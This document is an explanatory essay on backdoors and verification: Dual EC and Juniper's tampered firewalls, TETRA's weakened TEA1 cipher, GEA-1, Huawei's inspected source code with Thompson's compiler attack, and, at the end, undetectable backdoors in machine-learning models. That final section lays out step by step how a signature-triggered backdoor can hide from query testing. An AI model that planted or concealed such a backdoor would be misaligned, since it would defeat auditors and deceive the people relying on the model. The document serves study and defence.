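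Richard George, a former technical director at the NSA, said in May 2014 that the agency had wanted the algorithm for its own use, had expected its slowness to put everyone else off, and had been happy for others to choose their own constants. The reported payment to RSA is hard to reconcile with this account. Bernstein and colleagues also point to a revision of the standard in March 2007. In the 2006 version, users could mix extra data into the state between requests, which often stopped the attack. The revision added another state update, which made the attack work again, although an attacker still had to guess the extra data. The official reason was to protect earlier outputs if someone stole the state, but a simpler change would have done that without helping an eavesdropper.

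George also said that nobody had demonstrated the attack in practice with constants of their own, but Bernstein, Lange, Niederhagen and several other researchers had posted such a demonstration the month before. They put a Q whose key they knew into four software libraries that protect web connections (after fixing a bug in one of them) and recovered the secret keys. On a cluster of 16 processors, the attack took about two and a half seconds against one version of BSAFE and about an hour against another. The demonstration showed that anyone who knew the d behind the NSA's constants could read such traffic, but not whether the NSA knew it.

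NIST told users to stop using Dual EC in September 2013, removed it from a draft of the standard in April 2014 and formally dropped it in 2015 (Barker, Feldman and Witte, 2015). In its history of the standard, NIST cites the public's lack of confidence and its own review of the algorithm, but does not say that the NSA planted a backdoor. Kelsey (2015), in *Dual EC DRBG and NIST Crypto Process Review*, is franker about NIST's part. He says that the NSA supplied the algorithm, that NIST relied on the agency because it lacked its own expertise in elliptic curves, and that the editors ignored or minimised outside criticism. NIST's Visiting Committee on Advanced Technology, in *NIST Cryptographic Standards and Guidelines Development Process* (2014), recommended that NIST be able to assess the NSA's advice and reject it when necessary.

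The case against the NSA is strong, but it rests on leaked memos, emails and a reported contract. Nobody has published d.

### An intruder changes the constant

Ron Rivest, a cryptographer who took part in the 2014 review, said the damage to NIST's credibility was considerable, according to Threatpost, a security news site. He thought the damage to users might be small because few might have used Dual EC. But Juniper's NetScreen firewalls were using it at the time, with a constant that an intruder had chosen.

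Organisations use these firewalls to run virtual private networks (VPNs), encrypted links that carry internal traffic over the public internet. Juniper added Dual EC to the firewalls' operating system, ScreenOS, in 2008. In 2013, after the Snowden reports, it assured customers that the weakness did not affect them. It said ScreenOS used Juniper's own points instead of NIST's and passed Dual EC's output through another generator, X9.31, which would hide the patterns an attacker needed.

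On 17 December 2015 Juniper announced that an internal review had found unauthorised code that could let an attacker decrypt VPN connections. It published corrected software but no explanation. *Where Did I Leave My Keys?* (Checkoway, Maskiewicz and colleagues, 2018) reconstructs what happened from dozens of versions of the firmware (the software that runs on the device). The researchers had no source code, so they translated the machine instructions back into readable form.

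They found that in 2012 somebody with access to Juniper's source code had replaced Q. The firewall tests itself by running Dual EC on a fixed input and comparing the result with a stored value. The intruder had also changed that value, because the new Q would otherwise have failed the test. For about three years Juniper's official releases contained the intruder's Q, and anyone who knew the matching d could read VPN traffic without accessing the firewall.

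Juniper's second generator should have prevented this, but it never ran. The program was supposed to fill a 32-byte block of memory with X9.31 output, eight bytes at a time, using a counter to track its progress. Before filling the block, it called Dual EC to produce a new seed for X9.31. This step used the same counter and left it at 32, so the program treated the block as already full and skipped X9.31. The seeding step had also used the block as temporary storage, so it still held 32 bytes of raw Dual EC output, which the program returned as the finished random numbers. Several experienced researchers who suspected a bug in this routine read the code and missed it before another researcher, Willem Pinckaers, noticed the shared counter.

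The bug dated from the 2008 release, which also lengthened the nonces in Juniper's VPN connections from 20 bytes to 32. The longer nonces helped attackers, who need at least 26 bytes of one Dual EC output to recover the state, more than the old nonces could hold. Checkoway and colleagues know of no security benefit from nonces longer than 20 bytes.

To test their explanation, they bought a Juniper device, installed a Q whose d they knew, and recorded three VPN connections with different settings. They decrypted each connection using only its own recorded traffic. The attack had limits. With an older version of the connection protocol, for instance, a strong shared password would have kept the traffic safe.

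Juniper's first repair restored its original Q, and the company agreed to remove Dual EC only after the press covered the researchers' findings. It has never explained how it generated the original Q, so it is unclear whether anyone could read the traffic between 2008 and 2012. As far as the researchers know, Juniper's own engineers made the 2008 changes. Together the changes look suspicious, but the firmware can't show why they were made. The researchers say that Juniper's emails, bug reports and record of code changes might, but the company has refused to provide further details, even after a congressional hearing.

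### Why certification missed both weaknesses

Accredited laboratories certify cryptographic products under a US federal standard called FIPS 140-2. This includes conformance testing, in which a tester gives an algorithm fixed inputs and compares its outputs with the answers in the specification. A match is evidence that the product follows the specification, so a product with a backdoor passes if the backdoor is part of the specification.

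The rules for Dual EC made this worse. NIST says it initially dealt with the suspected weakness by giving users a way to generate their own points. But NIST advised against doing so in the same standard, and a product that used Dual EC with other points could not get certified. Kelsey says nobody seems to have ever used the option.

The failure at Juniper was in the certification, not the standard. The company had certified ScreenOS with X9.31 as its generator, and the laboratory failed to notice that the default settings never used X9.31. A test of X9.31 alone could have produced all the right answers. Checkoway and colleagues suggest that laboratories trace every random number a product uses back to the function that made it, or record which parts of the program actually run. Certification had also missed a simpler fault in OpenSSL, a free encryption library whose certified version failed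 its own self-test every time a user selected Dual EC.

Watching the firewalls' output would not have helped either. Apparently, nobody without the key could have distinguished the tampered versions' numbers from those of earlier versions. Theorists have since reproduced this property in neural networks. Accidental faults are often easier to see. *Verified Correctness and Security of mbedTLS HMAC-DRBG* (2017) describes how the Debian operating system's generator was broken for two years after a programmer removed a line of code by mistake. Researchers found that fault by testing the output.

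### Constants that anyone can check

The doubt about Q was avoidable. Certicom's patent application described a method in which the designer picks an arbitrary string of text, called a seed, and puts it through a hash function, which scrambles any input into a number of fixed length. The designer uses that number as the x-coordinate of Q, or tries another seed if no point has that x-coordinate, and then publishes the seed that worked. Anyone can repeat the calculation and confirm that it gives the same Q.

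This works because the designer has to choose the seed before seeing the point. A cheat who started with a secret number and calculated Q from it would then need a seed that hashes to that Q, and a good hash function makes such a seed practically impossible to find. Trying many seeds and choosing among the results doesn't help, since the designer would still have to solve the discrete logarithm problem to learn d. P must also come from a verifiable source or be a point that was already fixed. *A kilobit hidden SNFS discrete logarithm computation* (2016) describes a similar precaution for a common digital signature method, where the US standard suggests generating the large prime numbers from a published seed.

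In other algorithms, a designer could get a weak constant by trying many seeds. If one constant in a million is weak in a way only the designer knows, the designer can test a few million seeds and publish one that gives a weak constant. A seed that leaves the designer little choice, such as the first digits of π, makes this harder.

A published seed could also have exposed the tampering at Juniper. The intruder could replace Q but could not have found a seed that produced the new Q, so a customer who extracted Q from the firmware and recomputed it from the published seed would have noticed the mismatch. The customer would have had to do this on a separate computer, because an intruder who can rewrite the firewall's self-test can rewrite any other check the firewall runs on itself.

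## TETRA: a secret radio cipher opened by reverse engineering

TETRA (Terrestrial Trunked Radio) is a radio standard that the European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI) developed in the 1990s. Police forces, ambulance services, armies, railways and power companies in more than 120 countries use it to communicate. ETSI published most of the standard but kept the encryption algorithms secret. For about 25 years, only radio manufacturers and others who signed a non-disclosure agreement could see them.

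In 2023 three researchers at Midnight Blue, a Dutch security firm, published three of the four ciphers after extracting them from a commercial radio. They had found that one cipher, TEA1, shrinks its 80-bit key to 32 bits, few enough for a graphics card to try every possible key in under a minute.

| Cipher | Intended users | What Midnight Blue found |
| --- | --- | --- |
| TEA1 | General use worldwide, mostly infrastructure, but also some police and armies outside Europe | Key reduced to 32 bits |
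| TEA2 | Police, emergency services and armies in Europe | No serious weakness |
| TEA3 | Similar users outside Europe | An odd lookup table of unclear significance |
| TEA4 | General use, though hardly anyone adopted it | Not recovered |

### Getting the ciphers out of a radio

In *All cops are broadcasting*, Meijer, Bokslag and Wetzels (2023) describe three ways an outsider could obtain the algorithms: sign ETSI's agreement, steal a copy, or reverse-engineer a finished product. They chose reverse engineering because it was legal and let them publish their results, which the agreement would have barred. According to an account quoted in Schneier's *Backdoor in TETRA Police Radios*, they bought a radio on eBay and needed no help from ETSI or Motorola.

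ETSI required manufacturers to protect TETRA's ciphers against reverse engineering. The researchers first looked at firmware that radio amateurs had posted online. None of it contained the ciphers in readable form, but some files included a block of random-looking data that was probably encrypted code. They chose Motorola's MTM5400 radio, whose chip decrypted such a block inside a protected area of memory.

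The chip has two processors. A programming mistake in the radio's command interface let the researchers run their own code on one of them. The memory protection between the processors was switched off, so they could take over the other. They still could not read the protected area, and the block was encrypted with AES, a strong public cipher.

The researchers recovered the AES key by measuring how long decryption took. AES decryption uses a table of 256 entries, which the chip keeps in a small, fast memory called a cache. They found they could remove the first 32 entries from the cache, which slowed lookups of those entries slightly. Before the first lookup, AES combines each input byte with a secret key byte, bit by bit, the same way cipher machines combine a message with a keystream. The result determines which table entry the chip reads.

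For each of the 256 possible values of one input byte, the researchers randomised the other bytes and averaged the time over 8,192 runs. In their published example, a run took roughly 1,482 clock ticks, and the values from 32 to 63 took about one tick longer than the rest. This happens only if the first three bits of the key byte are 001. Applied to all 16 bytes, the method gave 48 of the key's 128 bits, and a more complex version gave the rest.

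The decrypted block contained machine instructions, which the researchers rewrote in a standard programming language. They could check their version by running the original instructions on a development board and comparing the outputs.

Reverse engineering gave the researchers the complete design, which no amount of querying could have revealed. The result also applied to every radio that uses TEA1, because radios from different makers must compute the same cipher to communicate. Crypto AG, by contrast, could sell both sound and rigged versions of the same machine.

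### From 80 bits to 32

TEA1 accepts an 80-bit key and compresses it to fit a 32-bit register. The keystream then depends only on those 32 bits and a public counter that tracks the time. Each 32-bit value corresponds to 2^48 (about 281 trillion) different 80-bit keys, all of which encrypt a message identically.

An attacker who tries a billion keys a second would need:

2^32 / 10^9 ≈ 4.3 seconds for TEA1

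2^80 / 10^9 ≈ 1.2 × 10^15 seconds, or about 38 million years, for a true 80-bit key

Meijer and colleagues searched all 2^32 values in 52 seconds on a GTX 1080, a graphics card made for video games. That is about 83 million keys a second.

The attacker also has to recognise the right key. TETRA networks send some control messages four times at fixed intervals, each time with a different keystream because the counter has advanced. Only the right key decrypts all four to the same text. An eavesdropper can therefore break TEA1 with a receiver and a computer, without transmitting anything, and can also decrypt old recordings. Each 32-bit key works on only one radio channel, but from three such keys the researchers could calculate the full 80-bit key, which works across the whole network, in seven minutes.

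In principle, a well-equipped customer could have discovered the reduction without seeing the algorithm. It could have loaded random 80-bit keys into a radio, reset the counter to the same value each time, recorded a long stretch of keystream for each key and looked for two keys that produced the same keystream. For an even chance of finding such a pair, it would have needed about 1.3 trillion keys if all 80 bits mattered, but only about 77,000 with TEA1. Studying the keystream from a single key, however thoroughly, would not have revealed the reduction.

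### The argument over the word "backdoor"

Midnight Blue called the reduction a backdoor. ETSI (2023) rejected the word, saying it had specified TETRA's security with national security agencies and that export rules determined the strength of the encryption.

Brian Murgatroyd, who chairs the ETSI committee responsible for TETRA, confirmed to the journalist Kim Zetter in *Interview with the ETSI Standards Organization That Created TETRA "Backdoor"* that TEA1 needed the reduction to be exportable. SAGE, an ETSI group of cryptographers, some of whom worked for governments, had designed the algorithm. Murgatroyd said the TETRA project learned of the reduction only when SAGE delivered the algorithm. An ETSI spokeswoman added that manufacturers knew and could have advised their customers.

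Both sides therefore agree that the designers weakened TEA1 on purpose. Anyone who knows the algorithm can exploit this weakness, unlike the one in Dual EC, so TEA1 violates Kerckhoffs's principle.

Researchers at Ruhr University Bochum had received TEA1 and TEA2 from an anonymous source and noticed the same weakness, but did not intend to publish it. Hackaday's *Did TETRA Have a Backdoor Hidden in Encrypted Police and Military Radios* (2023) cites a leaked 2006 American diplomatic cable that described the encryption in Italian TETRA radios proposed for sale to Iran as "less than 40-bits". One of TEA1's developers told Crypto Museum that the reduction was in the ETSI specification and clearly visible in the code, but a pipeline operator that bought the radios could see neither the specification nor the code.

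The export rules explain why TEA1 was weak, but not why ETSI's public documents gave its key length as 80 bits without mentioning the reduction. When Zetter asked why ETSI hadn't told users, Murgatroyd replied that the algorithms were private. He conceded that this made it hard for customers to judge their own security.

He also assumed that 32 bits had been enough 25 years earlier. This is hard to defend, since a computer testing only 100,000 keys a second would have tried them all in 12 hours. Midnight Blue has since demonstrated the attack on a laptop from 1998.

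### Nineteen months of disclosure

Publishing at once could have let criminals listen to police radios before anyone had a chance to protect them, so the researchers chose coordinated disclosure, in which the finder of a flaw first tells those who can fix it and agrees on a publication date. Midnight Blue informed the Dutch National Cyber Security Centre in December 2021 and then worked with ETSI, manufacturers and government agencies. (Crypto Museum puts the first report a year earlier, but the researchers' paper gives 2021.) The parties planned to wait a year and later extended the delay so that operators could install updates. The public learned of the flaws in July 2023 and got the algorithms in August, except for one that conceals the identities of radios, which the researchers agreed to hold back until December.

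They had reported five flaws. One was that TETRA has no cryptographic check to reveal whether somebody has altered an ordinary encrypted message, and their paper proposes no separate remedy for it. The delay helped with some of the other four more than others:

| Flaw | What an attacker could do | Remedy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| TEA1's short key | Decrypt traffic by listening | Switch ciphers or add another layer of encryption |
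| Reused keystream, with any of the ciphers | Decrypt messages by posing as a base station | Update the radios' firmware |
| Weak encryption of identities | Work out which radios are present by listening | Change the standard |
| Predictable random numbers at login | Pose as the network to some radios | Update the radios' firmware |

The researchers rated two flaws critical, TEA1's short key and keystream reuse. If a radio encrypts two messages with the same keystream, someone who can guess the first can calculate the second. To avoid this, TETRA makes the keystream depend on the time, but radios take the time from unauthenticated broadcasts. An attacker with a strong enough transmitter can set a radio's clock back and make it reuse an old keystream. To decrypt messages from the base station, the attacker sends the radio test messages, each relying on a guess about one more bit of the keystream.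 The radio acknowledges a message only if the guess is right.

Meijer and colleagues tested this attack on a Motorola base station they had modified to use TEA1, and it reliably recovered the keystream from their radio. They did not try to overpower the signal of a working network. A firmware update can make radios reject suspicious clock changes, but some models will never receive one. The researchers warn that one unpatched radio leaves the whole network vulnerable.

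TEA1 cannot be repaired because a radio with a corrected cipher could no longer communicate with radios still using the original, so an operator would have to update or replace every device at once. TEA2 is the obvious substitute, but ETSI restricted it to European public safety and military users.

ETSI's response to the findings was too favourable in two places. It said that the research had found no weaknesses in TEA3 "following extensive analysis", but the researchers had advised against using TEA3 until somebody analysed it properly. Murgatroyd told Zetter that, apart from TEA1, the flaws had nothing to do with the secret algorithms. That is true of the reused keystream, which anyone could have found in the public documents. But according to Meijer and colleagues, the identity and login flaws became apparent only once they had the algorithms. They suspect that the secrecy also discouraged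 people from studying the public part.

ETSI had released three new ciphers in 2022, and in July 2023 Murgatroyd said these would stay secret too, on the "strong recommendation" of governments. But by November, ETSI's committee had unanimously agreed to publish all seven ciphers and the authentication algorithms, because public scrutiny can expose flaws before a system is widely deployed (ETSI, 2023).

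ETSI had recommended that TEA1 users add end-to-end encryption, an extra layer that only the sender's and receiver's radios can remove. Meijer and colleagues cautioned in 2023 that they could not vouch for it, since the available products were proprietary and hard to obtain. Schneier (2025), in *Encryption Backdoor in Military/Police Radios*, relayed a news report that the team had since examined one product and found that it compressed its 128-bit key to 56 bits. A machine testing a billion keys a second would need a little over two years to try them all, and a thousand such machines would need 20 hours. Customers who followed ETSI's advice and bought this product were still relying on a secretly shortened key, although it was much harder to break than TEA1's.

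### GEA-1 and the argument from improbability

Anyone who reads TEA1's code can see that it reduces the key. ETSI's SAGE group hid a similar reduction far better in GEA-1, a cipher it designed in 1998 for GPRS, an early mobile internet system. Beierle, Derbez and colleagues (2021) showed in *Cryptanalysis of the GPRS Encryption Algorithms GEA-1 and GEA-2* that GEA-1's 64-bit key gave only 40 bits of security. They received the algorithm from an anonymous source and confirmed it was genuine by checking it against published test values and commercial phones.

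GEA-1 turns the key into a 64-bit seed and uses it to fill three shift registers, A, B and C, which hold 31, 32 and 33 bits. The weakness is in how the seed fills A and C. For example, suppose a seed has four bits, s1 to s4, and each register holds two. Register A gets s1 + s2 and s3, while register C gets s1 + s2 and s4. Each register can take all four of its possible values, so neither looks wrong on its own. But their first bits always agree, so together they can take only 8 of the 16 possible combinations.

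In GEA-1, registers A and C together hold 64 bits but can start in only 2^40 states. An attacker can store register B's output for each of its 2^32 starting states, then try each starting state of A and C and look up whether any output of B combines with theirs to give the known keystream. Beierle and colleagues did this in 25 minutes on a cluster of four 64-core processors, after preparing a table of about 45 gigabytes. They needed only 65 known bits of keystream.

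To test whether the weakness could be accidental, they replaced the registers' wiring a million times with random wiring of the usual good kind and measured how many bits were lost. For registers the size of A and C, the largest loss was 9 bits, which occurred in only five samples, compared with 24 bits in GEA-1. They concluded that the weakness was very unlikely to have arisen by chance and was probably intentional.

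How strong is this argument? By the rule of three, a million samples without such a loss show with 95% confidence that its probability is below 3 in a million. Suppose someone initially gives a 1 in 1,000 chance that the designers weakened the cipher, and thinks that a deliberate weakness would take this form one time in ten. The odds that it was deliberate are then at least:

(0.001 × 0.1) / 0.000003 ≈ 33 to 1

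A sceptic could object that any of a hundred other oddities would have struck the researchers just as much. If each was equally improbable, the chance of finding at least one by accident could be a hundred times higher. The odds would then fall to about 1 to 3, and the million samples alone would not convince the sceptic.

The pattern in the samples is stronger evidence against an accident. Losses of 5, 6, 7, 8 and 9 bits occurred 1,490, 366, 86, 26 and 5 times, so each additional lost bit was roughly four times rarer. If that continued to 24 bits, the probability would be around 5 in 10^15, and an accident would be implausible even after allowing for any plausible number of other oddities that could have turned up. But this estimate extrapolates a long way from small counts. It also assumes that an honest designer would choose the wiring at random. A designer who followed some other rule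 might have caused the overlap without noticing, and random samples cannot rule this out.

Other evidence also suggests that the weakness was deliberate. ETSI's report on the design required GEA-1 to be exportable under the rules of the time. Its successor, GEA-2, followed about a year later, after governments had relaxed those rules, and does not have this weakness. Asked about the findings, an ETSI spokesperson told journalists that the organization had followed export regulations "that limited the strength of GEA-1", according to TechSpot's *New report finds early cellphone encryption algorithm was intentionally weakened by design*. ETSI thus confirmed the intent that the statistics had given good reason to suspect, but neither the statistics nor the statement establishes whether anyone used the weakness to spy on people.

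ETSI banned GEA-1 from new phones in 2013, but all six phone models from 2016 to 2018 that Beierle and colleagues list in their paper still supported it. Even when a network used a better cipher, a fake base station could sometimes make a phone switch to GEA-1 and reveal the key to an earlier conversation. The researchers warned manufacturers through the GSMA, the mobile industry's association, before publishing. From January 2021, the industry's certification scheme included tests that a phone does not support GEA-1.

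The odd lookup table in TEA3 shows why an improbable feature alone is weak evidence of intent. Two different inputs produce the same output, which leaves another output value missing. Meijer and colleagues had not seen this in any well-studied, unbroken cipher, and one cryptographer told Zetter that it "absolutely reeks of a deliberate backdoor". But the repeated value differs from the missing one by a single bit, and correcting that bit makes the table more like those in TEA1 and TEA2, as if someone had made a copying error. Murgatroyd said that British government cryptographers saw no problem, although Zetter noted that they might have reasons to say so. Gregor Leander, one of the researchers who broke GEA-1, examined the table with his team and called it very poorly done, but they found no way to exploit it.

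## Huawei in Britain: source-code inspection and the running product

In Britain, inspectors read the source code of the Chinese telecommunications company Huawei with its permission, in a laboratory it paid for. The researchers who examined TETRA, by contrast, had to break into a radio to see its ciphers. The inspectors found hundreds of security flaws, but for most of the laboratory's first decade they could not show that the code they read was the code running in British networks.

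### A laboratory inside the supplier

Huawei agreed to set up the laboratory in 2010 in response to British concerns, according to Fortune (2019). The Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) opened that November in Banbury, Oxfordshire. Huawei owned and funded it and employed its staff of about 40.

The British government controlled much of the rest. GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, led the appointment of senior staff. Permanent staff needed the same security clearance as intelligence officers, and three recruits who failed the vetting in 2017 had to leave. GCHQ's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) approved the list of products to examine.

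From 2014 an Oversight Board supervised the centre and published annual reports. The head of the NCSC chaired it, a Huawei executive was deputy chair, and the other members came from government, Huawei and the network operators BT and Vodafone. The *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2018* was the first to offer only "limited assurance" that Britain had dealt with the risks. The board had said in all three earlier reports that the risks were mitigated, as the Independent pointed out in *Huawei poses security risk to UK telecoms network, British spies warn*.

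The inspectors had source code, equipment and replicas of operators' networks for testing. NCSC staff could also question Huawei's engineers in China. On a visit to Shanghai in June 2018, they chose a common component, the encryption library OpenSSL, and had it looked up in Huawei's live development database. The search showed that Huawei was allowing its products to use an unmanageable number of OpenSSL versions, some with known flaws, although the company's presentation had described an orderly process.

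### Hundreds of flaws, and no sign of sabotage

HCSEC evaluated 39 products in 2018 and reported several hundred vulnerabilities and other problems to British operators. Many were basic, according to the Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2019* (2019). They included default passwords, weak cryptography and faulty handling of incoming messages that could let an attacker crash a device or overwrite its memory. HCSEC reported significantly more in 2019. The NCSC attributed the rise to better inspection and some badly written components, and did not think Huawei's products had got worse.

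The inspectors compared two versions of the software for a 4G base station, the radio equipment that connects phones to the network. The older version contained 70 full copies of OpenSSL, in four different versions. Huawei had cut this to six in the newer version, but that version still appeared to contain ten publicly known OpenSSL flaws, some dating from 2006.

HCSEC also counted how often the software copied data with unsafe functions, which don't check that the data will fit in the space available. It found more than 600 calls to unsafe functions, which Huawei's own rules prohibited, and more than 5,000 to safe ones. In some places, programmers had redefined a safe function's name so that it called the unsafe version, and a reviewer reading the source code would think the program made the check. HCSEC counted calls in the compiled program, which shows the function actually used. The Board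 thought some developers might be hiding bad practice instead of fixing it.

In 2019 HCSEC found critical flaws in Huawei's fixed-line network equipment. Operators had to take "extraordinary action" to protect themselves, according to the Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2020* (2020). Huawei repaired the flaws on time, but the repair added a command that switched off other protective checks in the product.

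The NCSC said it did not believe the defects came from Chinese state interference. Huawei's rotating chairman, Guo Ping, claimed that the 2019 report confirmed there were no backdoors in the company's technology (Huawei, 2019), but the report contained no such finding. The NCSC was describing only the defects it had found, and a backdoor can be made to look like a mistake, as the CIA and BND had required at Crypto AG. China, or any other country, also would not have needed a backdoor if it had found one of the accidental flaws first.

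### Does the source match the product?

Programmers write source code, but network equipment runs a binary, the machine instructions that a program called a compiler produces from the source. To connect what they read with what the networks ran, the inspectors had to:

1. obtain the complete source code and the tools that Huawei used to compile it;
2. build the product themselves in Banbury;
3. compare their binary with the one Huawei had released;
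4. check that operators had installed that release.

The Board calls a successful comparison binary equivalence. HCSEC first attempted one in 2011 but could not complete the first step. A team at Huawei's headquarters had been sending only the code for features that British operators had bought. Huawei promised the full code in December 2016 and appears to have supplied it from 2017. The new packages all contained more code than the old ones, so the inspectors had been working from incomplete source for years. The missing code may have been irrelevant, but the inspectors couldn't know that without seeing it. The Board described this problem in its 2017 report but still concluded that HCSEC had provided assurance that the risks were "sufficiently mitigated" (HCSEC Oversight Board, 2017).

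The next difficulty was that compiling the same source twice could give different binaries. This is common, because build tools often insert the date or process files in a varying order. At Huawei, some tools also changed their output depending on the computer's settings, and the virtual machines used for building contained leftovers from earlier builds.

A difference between two binaries might therefore be harmless or a backdoor, and its size doesn't indicate which. On Intel-type processors, the short forms of the instructions "jump if greater" and "jump if greater or equal" differ by a single bit. Using the wrong one can make a program write past the end of its allotted memory, which an attacker may be able to exploit. HCSEC did not insist on identical binaries, but the NCSC expected Huawei to be able to explain any differences easily. This is a weaker standard than a bit-for-bit match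 because someone has to judge each explanation.

By early 2018, Huawei and HCSEC had achieved a repeatable build of one of four pilot products, a piece of broadband equipment. But no British operator could install that version, because it depended on other software versions that the operators' networks did not have.

| Year | Product evaluations | Progress on matching source to product | Oversight Board's conclusion |
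| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2017 | 27 | One product, which no operator had installed | Limited assurance |
| 2018 | 39 | Checks on the other pilot products unfinished | Limited assurance |
| 2019 | 42 | Eight builds | Limited assurance |
| 2020 | 24 | Eight builds | "No overall improvement" in software quality |

The eight builds in 2019 were progress, but Huawei had produced them as a special project for Britain rather than through its normal process. Huawei also supplied too many versions. Britain's four operators used five versions of the same 5G base station that year, and HCSEC had to analyse each one. Even a perfect match would have shown only that the inspectors were reading the right code, and they would still have had to find the flaws in it.

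### Reproducible builds and Thompson's compiler

Free-software developers have a stricter way to check that a binary matches its source, called reproducible builds. They remove dates from the output, fix the order in which tools process files, and record the exact version of every tool. Anyone who then compiles the same source in the same environment gets the same binary, bit for bit. Debian's developers have done this for most of the operating system's packages. If several people rebuild a program independently, they will notice if an attacker has tampered with the official copy, unless the attacker has also corrupted all of their builds.

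But they could all be using the same rigged compiler. Ken Thompson, one of the creators of Unix, explained how this could work in his 1984 lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust*. He first changed a compiler so that whenever it compiled Unix's login program, it added a secret password that would open any account. Anyone reading the compiler's source would have seen this change, so he also made the compiler insert both changes whenever it compiled a new version of itself. After compiling this version once, he could delete both changes from the source, and the rigged binary would still add them to every new compiler built with it. The backdoor would remain even though the source code of both the login program and the compiler looked clean.

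If Huawei had supplied HCSEC with a compiler like this, the binary built in Banbury could have contained the same backdoor as the one built in China, and the two would have matched. There is no evidence that this happened, but comparing binaries could not have ruled it out.

David A. Wheeler, an American computer scientist, developed a test for Thompson's attack called diverse double-compiling. Suppose A is the suspect compiler's binary, s is its source code, and A reproduces itself exactly when it compiles s. The tester also needs a second compiler, T, from an independent source:

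B1 = the result of compiling s with T

B2 = the result of compiling s with B1

B1 will usually differ from A, because T translates the same source into different machine instructions. But if A contains no hidden rules that are absent from s, both are versions of the program that s describes, so they should do the same thing given the same input. Compiling s with either should therefore give the same result, and B2 should be identical to A. If A does contain such rules, B2 will differ from it.

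T can have faults, as long as they don't affect this compilation or reproduce the same hidden rules. The method also needs compilers that always give the same output for the same input, and some of Huawei's tools did not. A match shows that the compiler corresponds to its source code, but someone still has to read that code. None of these checks proves which program a remote machine is running now. Apple later tried to solve that problem for its AI servers.

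### Did it matter that Huawei paid?

Huawei paid for HCSEC, but the centre's record is good evidence that its inspectors did not go easy on the company. It reported hundreds of flaws to Huawei's customers, and its findings led to several years of damaging public reports. In 2019 it also delayed giving Huawei full details of a nationally significant flaw so that Britain could protect itself first. Assessors paid by AI companies now raise the same concern about leniency.

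The accounting firm Ernst & Young audited the centre's independence every year, at the government's expense, and found no major concerns. These audits covered matters such as budgets, hiring and reporting. They did not assess the quality of the technical work or whether a laboratory owned by the supplier was a good idea.

The auditors did find smaller lapses. In 2019 Huawei received three reports before the NCSC or the operators did, though all concerned low-impact problems. In 2020 it filled six of nine hardware requests late. A letter giving HCSEC's director authority over money, hiring and purchasing expired that December, and Huawei replaced it late. In its *Annual Report 2021* (2021), the Oversight Board also complains that an unspecified contractual matter had limited the NCSC's freedom to choose which products HCSEC examined.

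Huawei's control over what HCSEC received seems to have mattered more than its funding of the centre. A centre funded entirely by the government would have received the same incomplete source code, unless it had the power to demand the rest. Public funding would, however, have kept HCSEC off the trade blacklist on which the United States put Huawei's British company in 2019. Because Huawei owned the centre, it was blacklisted too and had trouble obtaining some of its testing tools. In November 2020 Huawei moved it into a separate company to get around the restrictions.

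### Huawei's promises and the 2020 exclusion

Huawei accepted the criticism of its engineering and promised to spend $2 billion over five years on improving it. In its *Media Statement Regarding the 2019 HCSEC Oversight Board Report*, Huawei said that it had a high-level plan and that finding the defects showed the inspection arrangement was working. The NCSC agreed that the arrangement was working but disagreed about the plan, and described the $2 billion as a proposed budget for unspecified activities. Huawei had made similar commitments since 2012, but the Board had seen no improvement.

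Huawei was better at fixing particular problems when the NCSC insisted. Many of its circuit boards used an old operating system in which a flaw in one program could expose every other program on the board. By the end of 2020, Huawei and the operators had updated or replaced 52% of the affected boards, and another 23% had reached the end of their supported life.

In January 2020 the British government decided that operators could keep using Huawei equipment under restrictions, provided that safeguards including HCSEC's work continued. In July it ordered them to remove the equipment from 5G networks by the end of 2027. The official reason was that new American export rules in May had restricted Huawei's access to chips made with American technology. Huawei was already replacing American components, and the NCSC feared that it and HCSEC could no longer provide enough assurance about some products.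 The British government did not claim that HCSEC had found a backdoor. The American government had also been pressing its allies to exclude Huawei, so technical concerns may not have been the only reason.

Better inspection would still have left some reasons to exclude Huawei. The NCSC aimed to have HCSEC evaluate each relevant product at least once every two years, but Huawei issued patches that changed large parts of its products. A company that was honest when inspectors read its code could later carry out an order from its government through an update, and nobody could tell from the source code whether Huawei would obey such an order.

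## Neural-network backdoors that testing cannot find

Huawei's inspectors could read the code they received, but someone who receives all the weights of a neural network sees only numbers, and a dishonest trainer can exploit this. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that a trainer can hide two kinds of backdoor. The first can be added to any model that sorts inputs into classes, and no feasible test that only queries the model can detect it. The second stays hidden even from someone who examines all the weights, but the proof covers only simple networks that differ greatly from language models.

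Most of the evidence on ordinary language models comes from experiments in which researchers planted backdoors and then tried to find them. Defenders have done much better in these experiments than the theorems might suggest, though usually under favourable conditions.

### A trigger that nobody can forge

Suppose a bank pays an outside company to train a model that approves or rejects loan applications. The model performs well when the bank tests it on applications the company has never seen. But the company can get any application approved by changing a few unimportant digits, such as the last digits of the amount requested, and it secretly sells this service to applicants.

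The company can build such a backdoor with a digital signature, a standard way to prove who wrote a message. The signer uses a secret key to compute the signature, a number that is valid only for that message. Anyone with the matching public key can check it. Nobody knows a feasible way to produce a valid signature without the secret key, even after seeing valid signatures on many other messages.

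The company starts with an honest model and adds a check to it:

1. The check treats most of the application as a message and the unimportant digits as a possible signature.
2. It uses the public key to test whether the signature is valid for that message.
3. If the signature is invalid, the model gives its honest answer.
4. If the signature is valid, the model gives whatever answer the company wants.

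An ordinary application will almost never contain a valid signature, so the altered model performs as well as the unaltered one. To find an application on which the two models differ, the bank would have to produce a valid signature without the secret key. Any program that could do this reliably could also forge signatures, so finding the backdoor through queries is as hard as forging a signature.

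The signature check contains only the public key, and every application needs its own signature, so a bank that catches one cheating applicant learns nothing that would help it produce another valid signature. A fixed password would be a weaker trigger, because someone who examined the model might find it, and anyone who saw it once could use it again.

Because the construction does not hide the check itself, an auditor with the weights might notice it, though they could not trigger it. Further training might not remove the check. Gradient descent, the usual training method, makes many small changes to the weights, each of which slightly reduces the model's errors. Goldwasser and colleagues show how to rebuild any network so that gradient descent leaves its weights unchanged.

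### Tampering only with the random numbers

The second construction adds no check for an auditor to notice. It applies to random-feature models, in which the trainer fills the first layer with random numbers and trains only the final layer. Each unit in the first layer has its own random list of numbers g and a random offset b. For an input x, it calculates:

cos(2π(g · x + b))

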